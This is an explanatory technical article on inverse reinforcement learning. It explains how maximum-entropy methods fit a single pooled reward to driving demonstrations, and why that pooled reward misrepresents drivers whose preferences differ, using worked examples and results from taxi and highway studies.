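# Representing differing human preferences when learning rewards from demonstrations

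## Learning rewards from people who want different things

Inverse reinforcement learning is a family of machine-learning methods that infer what people want from what they do. Given recorded behaviour, such as the routes drivers take across a city, an algorithm looks for a reward function (a rule that scores each situation and action) under which that behaviour would be sensible. *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Arora and Doshi, 2018) lists uses ranging from predicting taxi routes to teaching a remote-controlled helicopter advanced manoeuvres. Most methods assume that a single reward function explains all the recorded behaviour. That assumption is false when the people recorded want different things, and how much harm it does depends on what the reward is used for.

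People can differ widely even over a simple task such as choosing a route. Ziebart, Maas and colleagues (2008), in *Navigate Like a Cabbie*, asked 21 students who drove regularly in Pittsburgh to pick their preferred routes between familiar places under six conditions, including the morning rush hour, midnight and fresh snow. For the trip the students knew best, they chose among seven routes, and no more than eight students preferred the same route under any condition. Google Maps and Microsoft's MapPoint both recommended a route that at most two students preferred under any condition. Real trips also differ from what a route planner would advise. A GPS study, *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, found that over three weeks about two-thirds of its subjects did not use the path with the shortest travel time.

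The standard framework for such choices is the Markov decision process, which models a sequence of decisions. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a rule for how each action changes the state, and a reward for each action in each state. On a road network, the state is the road segment the driver is on, and an action is a turn on to the next segment. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas et al., 2008) models the Pittsburgh area's road network this way, with over 300,000 states and 900,000 actions. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. A trajectory is one recorded sequence of states and actions from start to end, here a single trip. The demonstrator is the person who makes the recorded trips.

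A feature is a measured property of a state or action on which the reward can depend, such as miles of motorway or the number of left turns. A linear reward is a weighted sum of features,

$$R(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{n} w_i f_i(s,a),$$

where $n$ is the number of features, $f_i$ is the $i$-th feature and $w_i$ its weight, so that a person's preferences come down to a list of weights. Take a route with 3.3 miles of highway, 2.0 miles of major streets, 0.3 miles of local streets and one hard left turn. Suppose a driver loses 1 point per highway mile, 2 per mile of major street, 4 per mile of local street and half a point for the turn. The route scores −9.0, and a five-mile alternative on local streets alone scores −20. A second driver loses 5 points per highway mile and only 1 per local mile, but agrees on the rest. For this driver the first route scores −21.3 and the alternative −5. The roads and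 the features are the same for both; the drivers part ways because their weights differ.

Inverse reinforcement learning takes recorded trajectories and a Markov decision process with the reward missing, and looks for the reward that best explains the trajectories. Many rewards can explain the same trajectories. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every trajectory optimal, so each method needs a further principle for choosing among the candidates. The classic method, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, makes a trajectory's probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. When Ziebart and colleagues introduced it, they fitted one list of weights to the trips of 25 taxi drivers and called the result the drivers' "collective utility function". This is a pooled reward, meaning a single reward function fitted to everyone's data as if it all came from one person.

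### Why recover a reward at all

A simpler approach copies the behaviour directly, by counting how often drivers turned left at each junction and predicting accordingly. When Ziebart and colleagues compared the two approaches on the taxi data, the best copying model predicted 86.2% of turns correctly and the reward-based model 91.0%, or 93.2% once it had traffic reports and the time of day. The gap was wider on whole routes, where the copying models' predictions matched about 62% of the distance drivers covered, against 82.6% for the reward-based model. Destination information made the copying models worse, since few past trips ended in exactly the same place. Their accuracy on turns fell from 85.8% without it to 59.3% with a grid of four million possible destinations. A reward-based model avoids this problem because a driver's preferences, such as a dislike of narrow streets, apply whatever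 the destination.

*Massively Scalable Inverse Reinforcement Learning in Google Maps* (Barnes, Abueg and colleagues, 2023) also shows that a reward takes fewer numbers to store than a policy. In a plain table, a reward needs one number for each pair of state and action, however many destinations there are. A policy that covers every destination needs a separate set of these numbers for each destination. With the Pittsburgh figures, that is roughly 900,000 numbers for the reward and 270 billion for the policy.

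Researchers can also use preferences to answer questions that they could not answer from a record of behaviour alone. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026), a survey that compares these methods with their counterparts in economics, gives the example of Danish taxes on new cars. The tax had varied little, so economists could not predict the effects of a cut from past behaviour alone. Instead, they estimated consumers' preferences, simulated the cut, and worked out whether citizens would be better off. Mistakes about differing preferences are likely to do the most damage in that last step, because whether a change makes someone better off depends on what that person wants.

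### Why demonstrations differ

Differences in what drivers want are only one of at least five reasons why two trips between the same places can differ.

Even one person does not always choose the same way. Rawat and Rust describe two readings of this randomness. Economists usually assume that a person makes a definite best choice each time, based partly on factors the observer cannot see. Machine-learning researchers usually build the randomness into the policy. The two readings can lead to the same formulas. *Trajectory Modeling via Random Utility* (2021) takes the economists' view of drivers and obtains maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning as a special case. Some apparent randomness comes from context. In the student survey, 15 of the 21 respondents changed route with the conditions, and a model with features for rush hour and snow can explain part of this variation without assuming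 that people differ.

Demonstrators also differ in skill and knowledge. The Pittsburgh taxi drivers had between one month and 40 years of experience. A forum post, *Data for IRL*, describes a person who takes a longer route because they don't know about the shortcut. An algorithm that assumes they know about it will wrongly infer that they prefer the longer route. *The traffic concentration effects of urban navigation services* (Cornacchia, Nanni and colleagues, 2026) treats limited knowledge and imperfect reasoning as error. In its simulations of three Italian cities, cars without navigation follow the fastest route with small random deviations that represent these limits. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (2026) does not assume that any demonstrator is optimal, and uses how far each one falls short to narrow down the candidate rewards.

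People can also differ in their planning horizon. Most Markov decision processes include a discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. Suppose a slow detour leads, 20 road segments later, to a stretch worth 10 points. At the moment of decision, that stretch is worth 8.2 points with a discount factor of 0.99 and about 0.1 points with a factor of 0.8. Two drivers with identical reward weights could therefore choose differently because one looks further ahead.

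Goals can also change within a single trajectory. *Offline Apprenticeship Learning for Human-Centric Environments* (Islam, 2026) studies students who work through problems with tutoring software. A student may begin a session by cautiously asking for help and later solve problems alone. Clinicians' priorities similarly shift as a patient's condition changes. A reward that stays fixed throughout the trajectory cannot describe either case, even if all the data come from one demonstrator.

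Finally, people have different preferences. Nine of the Pittsburgh students disliked routes through unfamiliar areas, eight liked them and four did not care. Some of Islam's students want to learn, while others want to finish efficiently. *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning* (2026) describes drivers who want the shortest distance and others who will go further for pleasant scenery. Differing preferences are the main subject from here on. The other four sources matter chiefly because they can be mistaken for differing preferences. One slow trip is compatible with all five explanations, and telling skill from preference takes extra assumptions or data.

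### What it means to represent a population

A model can represent a population by predicting its overall mix of behaviour, such as 38% of the students taking one route in the morning rush hour and 24% taking another. It can also recover the reward of each person, or of each group of people who share the same reward. Or it can provide a good basis for action, such as recommending a route to one driver or choosing a road scheme for everybody.

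Arora and Doshi consider similar measures for a single demonstrator and settle on the value lost, under the demonstrator's true reward, when the learned policy replaces the demonstrator's own. Comparing the learned reward directly with the true one can mislead, because rewards that differ only in scale or by a constant lead to the same best behaviour. So can comparing policies, since a difference in a single state may be trivial or may ruin the whole task.

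When people want different things, a model can predict the overall split of their choices perfectly and still misdescribe individual preferences and give poor advice. Suppose half the drivers in a town prefer the motorway and half prefer the coast road, each by a margin of 5 units of reward, and each driver picks a road with probability proportional to the exponential of its reward. A single reward that values the two roads equally predicts the even split exactly, but it wrongly describes every driver as indifferent. It is also a poor basis for advice, because each road is the wrong choice for half the town.

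The single reward also gives wrong forecasts. If a toll worth 1 unit is added to the motorway, the single reward predicts that the motorway's share of drivers will fall from 50% to 27%. The share only falls to 49%, because a toll of 1 seldom outweighs a preference of 5.

Rawat and Rust give an extreme version. Take the observed probability of each action in each state, $\pi(a|s)$, and declare the reward to be its logarithm:

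$$\hat r(s,a) = \log \pi(a|s).$$

Suppose the reward for each action is the logarithm of its observed probability in that state, and the model makes choice probabilities proportional to the exponential of reward plus future value. The observed probabilities add up to one in every state, so the value of any future state is log 1, which is zero, and looking ahead changes nothing. Exponentiating the reward then returns the observed probabilities, so the fit is perfect. But this reward only restates the behaviour. It generally differs from the true reward, and its predictions can go wrong as soon as the environment changes. The same method also perfectly fits the pooled choices of a thousand people who disagree, so a perfect match to how often people take each action is no evidence that anyone in the data has the fitted reward.

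A system can sometimes act well without knowing everyone's exact reward. If two drivers weigh tolls and scenery differently but share a best route to the airport, a navigation service does not need to tell them apart. Even knowing everyone's reward is not always enough to make a decision. A council that knew all its residents' preferences would still have to decide how much weight to give each resident's before it built a road.

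### Flexible rewards and many rewards

When a single linear reward fits pooled demonstrations badly, researchers can change two things that are easily confused. They can change the model's capacity, which is the range of reward functions it can express. A linear reward on a few features has low capacity, and a large neural network has high capacity. They can also change how many reward functions the model assigns to the population.

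In their Google Maps work, Barnes and colleagues isolated the effect of the reward's capacity by keeping the training method fixed and varying the form of the reward. In a test on a set of metropolitan areas, a linear reward predicted 45.5% of car trips exactly, a neural network 46.3%, and a network combined with a sparse linear part 50.3%. These changes affect how finely a reward can score a stretch of road, but they don't let it score the same stretch differently for different drivers. The full system has a separate reward for each geographic region, so each can fit local habits, but two neighbours with opposite tastes still share a reward.

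The number of rewards can grow while each stays simple. Ziebart and colleagues used 22 features, so a separate linear reward for each of the 25 taxi drivers would have taken 550 weights instead of 22, with each reward as inflexible as before. They mention that option but chose to pool the drivers, although using linear rewards did not require it. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026), which concerns people's judgements of text from language models, instead models each person with their own linear reward. The weights are drawn from a population distribution that may be continuous, so there can be as many rewards as people.

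A single neural network can represent many reward functions if it takes as an extra input the driver's identity or a hidden code inferred from the driver's past trips. Without such an input, the network gives the same rewards to two drivers who reach the same junction at the same hour and want to turn opposite ways, however many layers it has.

Learning a separate reward for each person would account for their differences, but there is usually too little data to do this well. In *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026), each user labels only a few segments of robot behaviour, and the labels are noisy, so a separate reward for each user is highly unstable. The method first learns a shared representation of states and actions from everyone's trajectories, then uses it to fit one reward to each cluster of users.

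## How maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning fits a linear reward

Ziebart and colleagues published the classic method for fitting a pooled reward in 2008. It takes recorded trips and a list of features, and returns a weight for each feature and a probability for every possible route. Many later methods for differing preferences keep its formula for route probabilities and change only where the weights come from.

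### From average features to route probabilities

With a linear reward, the reward of a whole trip depends only on the trip's feature totals. If $f_i(\tau)$ is the total of feature $i$ over trajectory $\tau$, such as its miles of motorway, then

$$R(\tau) = \sum_i w_i f_i(\tau) = w \cdot f(\tau).$$

Two trips with the same feature totals $f(\tau)$ get the same reward, even if they use different streets. The method summarises the data by the observed feature expectation $\tilde f$, the average of $f(\tau)$ over the recorded trips.

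Abbeel and Ng proposed in 2004 that a model of behaviour should reproduce these averages. In their companion paper on the taxi data, Ziebart and colleagues describe a driver whose trips in one month include 136.3 miles of interstate and 12 bridges. For the same starting points and destinations, the model should produce the same totals in expectation. But very different behaviour can also produce them. A model could avoid interstates and bridges on every trip except one, and on that trip circle the interstate for 136 miles and cross 12 bridges.

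To choose among the candidates, Ziebart and colleagues use the principle of maximum entropy, which the physicist Edwin Jaynes introduced in 1957. The entropy of a distribution over routes,

$$H(P) = -\sum_\tau P(\tau) \log P(\tau),$$

measures how evenly it spreads the probability. Of all the distributions with the right feature averages, the method picks the one with the greatest entropy, so that it favours no route more than the averages require.

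Suppose three routes connect two towns, with 0, 5 and 10 miles of motorway, and the recorded trips average 7 miles of motorway. Sending 30% of trips down the first route and 70% down the third gives that average, as does sending 60% down the second and 40% down the third. These distributions have entropies of 0.61 and 0.67. The distribution with the greatest entropy for that average, 0.97, sends 15.4% of trips down the first route, 29.2% down the second and 55.4% down the third.

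The general solution comes from Lagrange multipliers, the standard tool for maximising something under constraints. Give each feature's constraint a multiplier $w_i$, and give the requirement that probabilities sum to one a multiplier $\mu$. The quantity to maximise is then

$$-\sum_\tau P(\tau)\log P(\tau) + w \cdot \Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau) - \tilde f\Big) + \mu \Big(\sum_\tau P(\tau) - 1\Big).$$

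Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(\tau)$ to zero gives $\log P(\tau) = w \cdot f(\tau) + \mu - 1$, and therefore

$$P(\tau) = \frac{e^{w \cdot f(\tau)}}{Z(w)}, \qquad Z(w) = \sum_{\tau'} e^{w \cdot f(\tau')}.$$

The multipliers are the reward weights. Routes with equal reward are equally probable, and one extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as probable. In the motorway example the weight is 0.128 per mile, so five more miles of motorway make a route 1.9 times as probable.

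### Finding the weights

The same weights come out of maximum likelihood, the usual statistical method of choosing the parameters that make the data most probable. Take the exponential formula as given. For trips between the same two places, the average log-probability of a recorded trip is

$$\ell(w) = w \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(w),$$

and its gradient is

$$\nabla \ell(w) = \tilde f - \sum_\tau P(\tau) f(\tau),$$

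the observed feature averages minus the ones the model expects. The gradient is zero exactly where the two match, which is the constraint that the entropy argument started from. In the motorway example, a weight of zero makes all three routes equally likely, so the model expects 5 miles of motorway. That is 2 miles too few, so the algorithm raises the weight until the expected figure reaches 7.

When each action has only one possible outcome, the likelihood has no local maxima below the global maximum, so simple gradient ascent reaches it. This is because the curvature of $\log Z(w)$ in any direction is the variance of the feature totals in that direction, which is never negative.

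The data determine the best-fitting route probabilities, but many lists of weights can produce them. In the Pittsburgh features, each mile counts once under road type, once under speed and once under number of lanes, so adding one point per mile to every road-type weight and subtracting one from every speed weight changes no route's reward. Which list is chosen depends on the fitting procedure, and Ziebart and colleagues used one that tends to keep the weights small.

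Computing the expected feature totals is the slow step, because the number of possible routes grows exponentially with their length. Ziebart and colleagues avoid listing every route by making two sweeps over the road network.

The backward pass starts from the destination, which gets a score of 1. A road's score is the exponential of its own reward times the score of the junction it leads to, and a junction's score is the sum of the scores of the roads leaving it:

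$$Z_a = e^{r(a)} Z_{s'}, \qquad Z_s = \sum_a Z_a, \qquad P(a|s) = \frac{Z_a}{Z_s}.$$

After enough rounds, a junction's score equals the sum of the exponentiated rewards of all routes from there to the destination. The probability of taking a road is its share of the junction's score. The forward pass then carries probability along the roads from the origin, which gives the expected number of times a trip uses each road. Multiplying these numbers by the roads' features and summing gives the expected feature totals. The algorithm adjusts the weights and repeats both passes.

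Ziebart and colleagues illustrate the result with three equally good routes from A to B, two of which share an opening stretch. Because two good routes continue from the end of that stretch, the backward pass gives it twice the score of the separate route. Two-thirds of trips take the shared stretch and then split evenly, so each route gets a third of the trips. Some earlier models scored each turn only by the best route that follows it. They gave the separate route 50% of trips and the other two 25% each, and these shares change for the trip back from B to A. This fault, known as label bias, can make the best route less probable than a worse one.

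### When actions have uncertain outcomes

A turn on a road network leads to a known road, but a helicopter pilot's action can have several outcomes, depending on the wind. When outcomes are random, the 2008 paper multiplies each trajectory's exponentiated reward by the probability of its outcomes. This approximation assumes that randomness has only a limited effect on behaviour.

The 2008 formula can fail badly. Suppose a person chooses between a certain reward of 1 and a gamble that pays 3 or −3 with equal chance, and so is worth 0 on average. The formula gives the safe option a score of $e^1 = 2.7$ and the gamble a score of $\tfrac12 e^3 + \tfrac12 e^{-3} = 10.1$, so it predicts that the person will gamble 79% of the time, because the exponential inflates the lucky outcome. Rawat and Rust describe this kind of risk-seeking bias and trace it to an entropy that includes the environment's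 randomness as well as the person's. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the extra part "bonus entropy" and warns that it can draw a learned policy towards states just because their outcomes are random.

Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2010), in *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy*, corrected this. Causal entropy adds up the uncertainty of each action given only the states and actions so far, so no action can depend on an outcome that has not happened yet. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that the entropy of a whole trajectory splits into the entropy of the environment's transitions and the causal entropy of the actions. Maximising only the second part, with the same constraint on feature averages, gives

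$$Q(s,a) = w \cdot f(s,a) + \mathbb{E}[V(s')], \qquad V(s) = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}, \qquad \pi(a|s) = e^{Q(s,a) - V(s)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the value of an action, $V$ the value of a state and $\pi$ the policy. The average over outcomes now comes before the exponential, so the gamble has a value of 0 and the predicted share of gambling falls to 27%. Replacing the logarithm of the sum with a maximum gives the standard equations for optimal planning.

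*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that the 2008 and 2010 models are identical when each action has only one possible outcome. The correction therefore does not affect the theory behind the taxi study. The causal version is still in use, and *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to games among very large numbers of agents.

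Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2021) proved in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the original 2008 algorithm does not always compute the feature expectations its formula implies. They wrote an exact version and tested both on a 16-state problem in which moves sometimes go in an unintended direction, using 50 demonstrations. The value lost under the true reward averaged 55 with the exact algorithm and 634 with the original.

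### What matching the features guarantees

The method's main guarantee follows from linearity. Suppose all the demonstrations serve one reward with unknown weights $w^*$. The demonstrated trips then earn $w^* \cdot \tilde f$ on average, and the model's trips earn the dot product of $w^*$ and the model's expected features, so if the features match, the average rewards are equal whatever $w^*$ is. With a finite sample, the observed feature averages differ slightly from the true ones. If each of the model's expected feature totals is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, the gap in average reward is at most $\varepsilon$ times the sum of the absolute values of the true weights.

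This guarantee covers only average reward. The learned weights may differ from $w^*$, and the model may take different routes from the demonstrators. If the demonstrators drove badly, the model will do equally badly on average.

Still, the guarantee holds for imperfect demonstrations, where some older methods fail. Ziebart and colleagues showed this in 2010 with five simulated helicopter flights that attempted to hover with noisy controls. Another method, which searches for a reward that makes the demonstrated flight score higher than every alternative by a margin, performed poorly because no reward made a flight with the demonstrated features optimal. The maximum-causal-entropy model matched the demonstrators' average cost by design.

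The guarantee covers the model's randomised policy, but a navigation service usually recommends only the best route. In the motorway example, the best route under the learned weight always uses 10 miles of motorway, not the observed average of 7. For the helicopter, Ziebart and colleagues could also guarantee that the best controller under the learned cost would do at least as well as the demonstrators, but that result relied on the cost being quadratic.

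The guarantee depends mainly on two premises. The first is that the reward is linear in the listed features. If drivers care about scenery and no feature measures it, matching the other features does not ensure that the model's trips are as scenic as the drivers' own. The second is that all the demonstrations reflect the same true weights. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL* (Kang, 2026) explicitly states a similar premise, that the data come from a single expert policy. When drivers have different weights, the guarantee is only that the model's trips will be worth as much to each driver as the pool's average trip, which may be worth far less to that driver than their own trips.

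### The Pittsburgh taxi study

Ziebart and colleagues tested the method on 12 weeks of GPS data from the 25 taxi drivers, covering over 100,000 miles and 3,000 hours of driving. They matched the traces to the road map and split them into about 13,000 trips wherever a taxi stood still for long enough. After discarding roughly 30% as too short, too noisy or too circular, they trained on a fifth of the rest and kept 7,403 trips for testing.

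The 22 features were the miles driven in each category of road type, speed and number of lanes, and the number of each kind of turn. The same pooled weights applied to every destination. To save computation, the fit included only reasonably good routes.

The test compared each model's predicted route with the real one, given the trip's start and end. The simplest baseline picked the fastest route from estimated travel times. The margin-based baseline was the kind of method that later failed on the helicopter, and the turn-based baseline had label bias.

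| Model | Distance matched | Trips at least 90% matched | Average log-probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.38% | 43.12% | – |
| Margin-based | 75.29% | 46.56% | – |
| Turn-based, most likely route | 77.30% | 50.37% | −7.91 |
| Turn-based, lowest-cost route | 77.74% | 50.75% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.79% | 52.98% | −6.85 |

The maximum-entropy model beat every baseline on each measure, and the differences were statistically significant. Most of its gain over the fastest-route rule came from learning weights at all, since the turn-based model, which also learned them, already matched 77.74% of the distance. The maximum-entropy model's advantage over the turn-based model was clearer in the probabilities they gave the drivers' actual routes. Its average log-probability was 1.06 higher, so the geometric mean of its probabilities was about 2.9 times as high.

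The 78.79% figure is a share of distance, although Rawat and Rust report that the method correctly predicted "nearly 80% of paths". By the 90% standard, the model predicted 53% of trips. This rose to 61.0% in the companion paper, which used 80% of the trips for training and added features for traffic and time of day.

Snoswell and colleagues later tested route prediction on trips from a dataset of 442 Porto taxis. Their exact algorithm predicted routes best, and the 2008 algorithm did worse than always choosing the shortest route. This is surprising given the Pittsburgh results, especially as neither road network has random outcomes. It may be because the restricted class of routes in Pittsburgh prevented some of the 2008 algorithm's errors.

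None of these tests shows whether the Pittsburgh drivers had different preferences. Ziebart and colleagues divided the data by trip, not by driver, and did not report accuracy for each driver. The 47% of trips that the model missed could reflect disagreement between drivers, missing features or inconsistency. Fitting each driver separately would have left only about 74 training trips per driver to estimate 22 weights. Assigning trips to drivers would also have been imperfect, because a few drivers shared a taxi and its GPS logger. Ziebart and colleagues wrote that observing a single user would make it easy to personalise route recommendations, but they did not try it.

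### The same model in economics

Economists had reached the same formula from their own reading of randomness, in which factors hidden from the observer decide each choice. In the random utility model that Daniel McFadden developed in the 1970s, these factors add a shock to the reward of each option, and the person picks the option with the highest total. If the shocks are independent draws from a Gumbel distribution, a bell-like curve with a long right tail, the probability of choosing option $k$ is

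$$P(k) = \frac{e^{R_k}}{\sum_j e^{R_j}}.$$

This is the multinomial logit model. With whole routes as the options and a linear reward, it is exactly the maximum-entropy formula.

John Rust extended the idea to sequences of decisions in 1987. In a dynamic discrete choice model, every available action gets a new shock at each step. The person knows the current shocks but not later ones, and chooses with the future in mind. Rawat and Rust show that this leads to the same equations for $Q$, $V$ and $\pi$ as maximum causal entropy, apart from a discount factor that either model can include.

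Kang gives a full proof, which rests on a double identity:

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\max_a \big(Q(s,a) + \epsilon_a\big)\Big] = \log \sum_a e^{Q(s,a)} = \max_q \Big\{\sum_a q_a Q(s,a) + H(q)\Big\}.$$

The left side is the economist's value of a state, which is the expected value of the best action when each action's value includes a Gumbel shock $\epsilon_a$ with mean zero and a standard spread. The right side is the value for someone who chooses actions at random with probabilities $q$ and gains from entropy as well as from reward. Both sides equal the same logarithm, so the two models assign the same value to every state and predict the same choices. We therefore can't tell from a record of states and actions whether a driver chose at random or had a hidden reason each time.

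The fitting procedures match too. Rust's nested fixed-point algorithm has an outer loop that adjusts the weights to raise the likelihood and an inner loop that solves the value equations for each trial set of weights. In maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning, the gradient step corresponds to the outer loop and the backward pass to the inner loop.

In the economic version, doubling every weight has the same effect on choices as halving the spread of the shocks. Since the model fixes that spread, a small fitted weight can mean either that drivers care little about a feature or that their choices are erratic.

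The model also assumes that the shocks are independent from one step to the next. Rawat and Rust call this assumption restrictive and say economists make it mainly for ease of computation. A driver who avoids bridges on every trip for years has a lasting preference rather than a series of independent shocks. If the other drivers don't share that preference, a model with one list of weights can only treat it as noise.

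## What one linear reward loses when demonstrators disagree

For trips between the same two places, maximum-entropy inverse reinforcement learning chooses the reward weights $w$ that maximise $w \cdot \tilde f - \log Z(w)$, where $\tilde f$ is the average feature totals of the recorded trips. The trips affect the weights only through these averages, so two populations with the same averages get the same pooled reward, however differently their members behave. The learned reward also doesn't depend on who took which trip.

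If everyone has the same weights and the model is right, this loses nothing, because the averages contain all the information in the trips about the weights. When people disagree, the averages can leave out most of what they want.

### Different populations, same reward

Suppose walkers on a path meet a large puddle. They can pass it on the left, wade through the middle or pass it on the right. The only feature is their position, which is −1, 0 or 1 respectively. Half the walkers have a weight of −3 on position and half have a weight of +3. A walker with a weight of −3 values the three options at 3, 0 and −3, so goes left 95.0% of the time, through the middle 4.7% and right 0.2%. Walkers with a weight of +3 do the reverse. Overall, 47.6% of walkers go left, 47.6% go right and 4.7% wade through.

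The walkers' average position is 0, and a pooled weight of 0 matches it. But that weight makes all three options equally good, so the model predicts that 33% of walkers go through the puddle, seven times the true share. The average position would also be 0 if the crowd didn't care where it walked, or if everyone waded through the middle. The fitted weight is 0 in all three cases, but its prediction is correct only for the crowd that doesn't care.

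Comparing the predicted shares with the recorded ones would reveal this error. In other cases the shares match perfectly and the reward is still wrong. Suppose three routes join two towns, and each is scored for speed and scenery. The fast route scores (1, 0), the scenic route (0, 1) and a middling route (0.4, 0.4). Half the drivers care only about speed, with weights (5, 0), and the other half care only about scenery, with weights (0, 5). A driver who cares about speed values the fast, scenic and middling routes at 5, 0 and 2, and takes them on 94.7%, 0.6% and 4.7% of trips.

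Across the population, the fast and scenic routes each get 47.6% of trips, and the middling route gets 4.7%. A pooled reward with a weight of about 11.6 on each feature reproduces all three shares exactly. This fit is unsurprising because the shares must add up to one, so only two can vary freely, and here two weights are enough to match them.

No driver has a weight above 5 on anything. The drivers avoid the middling route because it offers much less of the one thing they want. The pooled reward instead gives every driver equal weights on speed and scenery, so the middling route is worse only because its scores add up to 0.8 rather than 1. Those weights have to be very large for such a small gap to make nearly every driver avoid the route.

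Suppose a compromise route opens with scores of (0.6, 0.6). Every driver values it at 3 and their favourite route at 5. But under the pooled reward, the compromise is worth 13.9, while the fast and scenic routes are worth 11.6 each.

| Route | True share before | Pooled prediction before | True share after | Pooled prediction after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fast | 47.6% | 47.6% | 42.2% | 8.2% |
| Scenic | 47.6% | 47.6% | 42.2% | 8.2% |
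| Middling | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.2% | 0.8% |
| Compromise | – | – | 11.4% | 82.8% |

The pooled reward predicts that 83% of trips will use the new route, when only 11% will. A population of identical drivers, all with weights of 11.6, would have produced the same shares on the original three routes, and 83% of their trips would use the new one. Pooling discards the records of who took each trip, which we could use to tell these two populations apart, because a driver who cares about speed takes the fast route on 95% of trips, while one of the identical drivers takes it on only 48%.

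Adding a second fast road, also with scores of (1, 0), would expose another error in the pooled reward. Most of the new road's traffic would come from the existing fast road, and the scenic route's share would only fall from 47.6% to 47.2%. The pooled reward predicts a fall to 32.3%. In its formula, the ratio between two routes' probabilities depends only on those two routes, so a new road must take traffic from all the others in proportion to their existing shares.

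Economists call this property the independence of irrelevant alternatives. *RLHF and IIA* (2023) illustrates it with a choice between "dog" and "cat", each picked half the time. Adding "feline" as a third option cuts the predicted share for "dog" to a third, but if half the population prefers dogs, the share should stay at a half. In *Learning Correlated Reward Models* (2025), Cherapanamjeri, Daskalakis and colleagues object that the assumption collapses everyone's preferences into one universal utility function. They use a model that lets the unobserved parts of a person's liking for different options be correlated, so someone who unexpectedly likes one fast road probably likes the other too.

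### What the imitation is worth to each driver

Ziebart and colleagues state their guarantee of equal average reward for a single agent, and it fails for individuals when demonstrators disagree. In the three-route example, a driver who cares about speed gets an average reward of

$$5 \times 0.947 + 2 \times 0.047 = 4.83$$

from their own choices. The pooled model matches the population's average features perfectly, yet its choices are worth only

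$$5 \times 0.476 + 2 \times 0.047 = 2.48$$

to the same driver. Picking one of the three routes at random would be worth 2.33, so the imitation is barely better than chance for this driver. By symmetry, the same is true for a driver who cares about scenery.

The general formula is short. Let person $i$ have weights $w_i$ and produce average feature totals $f_i$, and let $\bar w$ and $\bar f$ be the population averages. People's own behaviour is worth $w_i \cdot f_i$ to them, averaged over $i$. The pooled imitation produces $\bar f$ for everybody, which is worth $\bar w \cdot \bar f$ on average. The difference is

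$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_i w_i \cdot f_i - \bar w \cdot \bar f = \sum_k \operatorname{Cov}(w_k, f_k),$$

where $N$ is the number of people and the covariance for feature $k$ measures how far the people who care more about that feature also get more of it. In the route example the covariance is 1.18 for each feature, which gives the total loss of 2.35. Real people get what they want by choosing differently from one another, and a model that gives everyone the same mix of routes removes that benefit.

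If all the demonstrators follow the maximum-entropy model and face the same options, the loss can't be negative, because $\log Z(w)$ is convex. Convexity means that when people's weights differ, their feature totals on average differ in the same direction as the weights. So a pooled imitation may be better for some people than their own behaviour, but never for the population on average.

### Pooled and individual fits on real data

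These examples use extreme disagreement, so it matters how much real people differ. *Driving Behavior Modeling using Naturalistic Human Driving Data with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Huang, Wu and Lv, 2020) compares individual and pooled linear rewards for drivers on a 640-metre stretch of US Highway 101. Its maximum-entropy model chooses among about 30 five-second manoeuvres. The reward depends on speed, comfort, the distance to the cars in front and behind, and how hard the manoeuvre makes other drivers brake.

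Researchers fitted separate reward weights for each of 100 drivers, using 35 short segments of that person's driving, and tested them on another 15. They also fitted a general reward to 150 segments from 20 vehicles. The error was the distance between the driver's actual position after five seconds and the closest of the model's three most likely predictions. It averaged 2.07 metres for the individual rewards and 2.68 metres for the general one, a statistically significant difference. For a standard rule-based model of car-following and lane changes, it was 4.50 metres. The general reward therefore achieved about three-quarters of the individual rewards' improvement over the rule-based model.

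The test probably exaggerates the benefit of individual rewards. Each vehicle was recorded for only 50 to 70 seconds, and Huang and colleagues cut this into 50 five-second segments, which must overlap. They split the segments randomly between training and testing, so many test segments must share several seconds with training ones. The weights may also reflect the driver's lane or the surrounding traffic in that minute rather than any lasting preference.

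The individual rewards were also more sensitive to errors in forecasting other cars' movements during testing. The main test replayed the recorded movements of surrounding cars, which a real vehicle couldn't know in advance. When Huang and colleagues used a model's forecasts instead, the error rose from 2.07 to 2.32 metres for the individual rewards but only from 2.68 to 2.72 metres for the general one. When they also used the forecasts to learn the rewards, the general reward's error rose more, to 3.16 metres, compared with 2.35 metres for the individual rewards.

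*Navigation Made Personal* (Delling, Goldberg and colleagues, 2015) used much longer records for each person, with GPS data from 85 volunteers in the Washington state area and a median of 188 trips each. The study fitted a separate version of Bing Maps' route-scoring formula, which has more than 50 adjustable parameters, to each driver. It searched for parameter values that made the recorded trips the best-scoring routes, rather than using maximum entropy. On trips left out of the fitting, the share of GPS points within 10 metres of the predicted route rose by 7.5% on average over Bing's standard settings. For the driver who benefited most, it rose from 48% to 71%.

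Some of that gain may not come from individual differences. Bing's settings were meant to suit an average driver, and Delling and colleagues did not fit one set of parameters to all 85 volunteers for comparison. If these drivers shared habits that the standard settings missed, a pooled fit would have improved the predictions too. But the fitted parameters did differ. Some drivers preferred freeways, some kept the distance short, and some avoided turns as much as possible.

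An average gain can also hide how much worse a pooled reward fits some people than others. Liao, Zhao and colleagues (2022), in *Driver Digital Twin for Online Prediction of Personalized Lane Change Behavior*, recorded two people merging on to a main road while another car approached the same point. One usually slowed down and merged behind the other car, while the second accelerated and cut in front. Switching from a pooled reward to an individual one cut the average error in predicted position from 1.05 to 1.03 metres for the cautious driver and from 2.05 to 1.48 metres for the aggressive driver.

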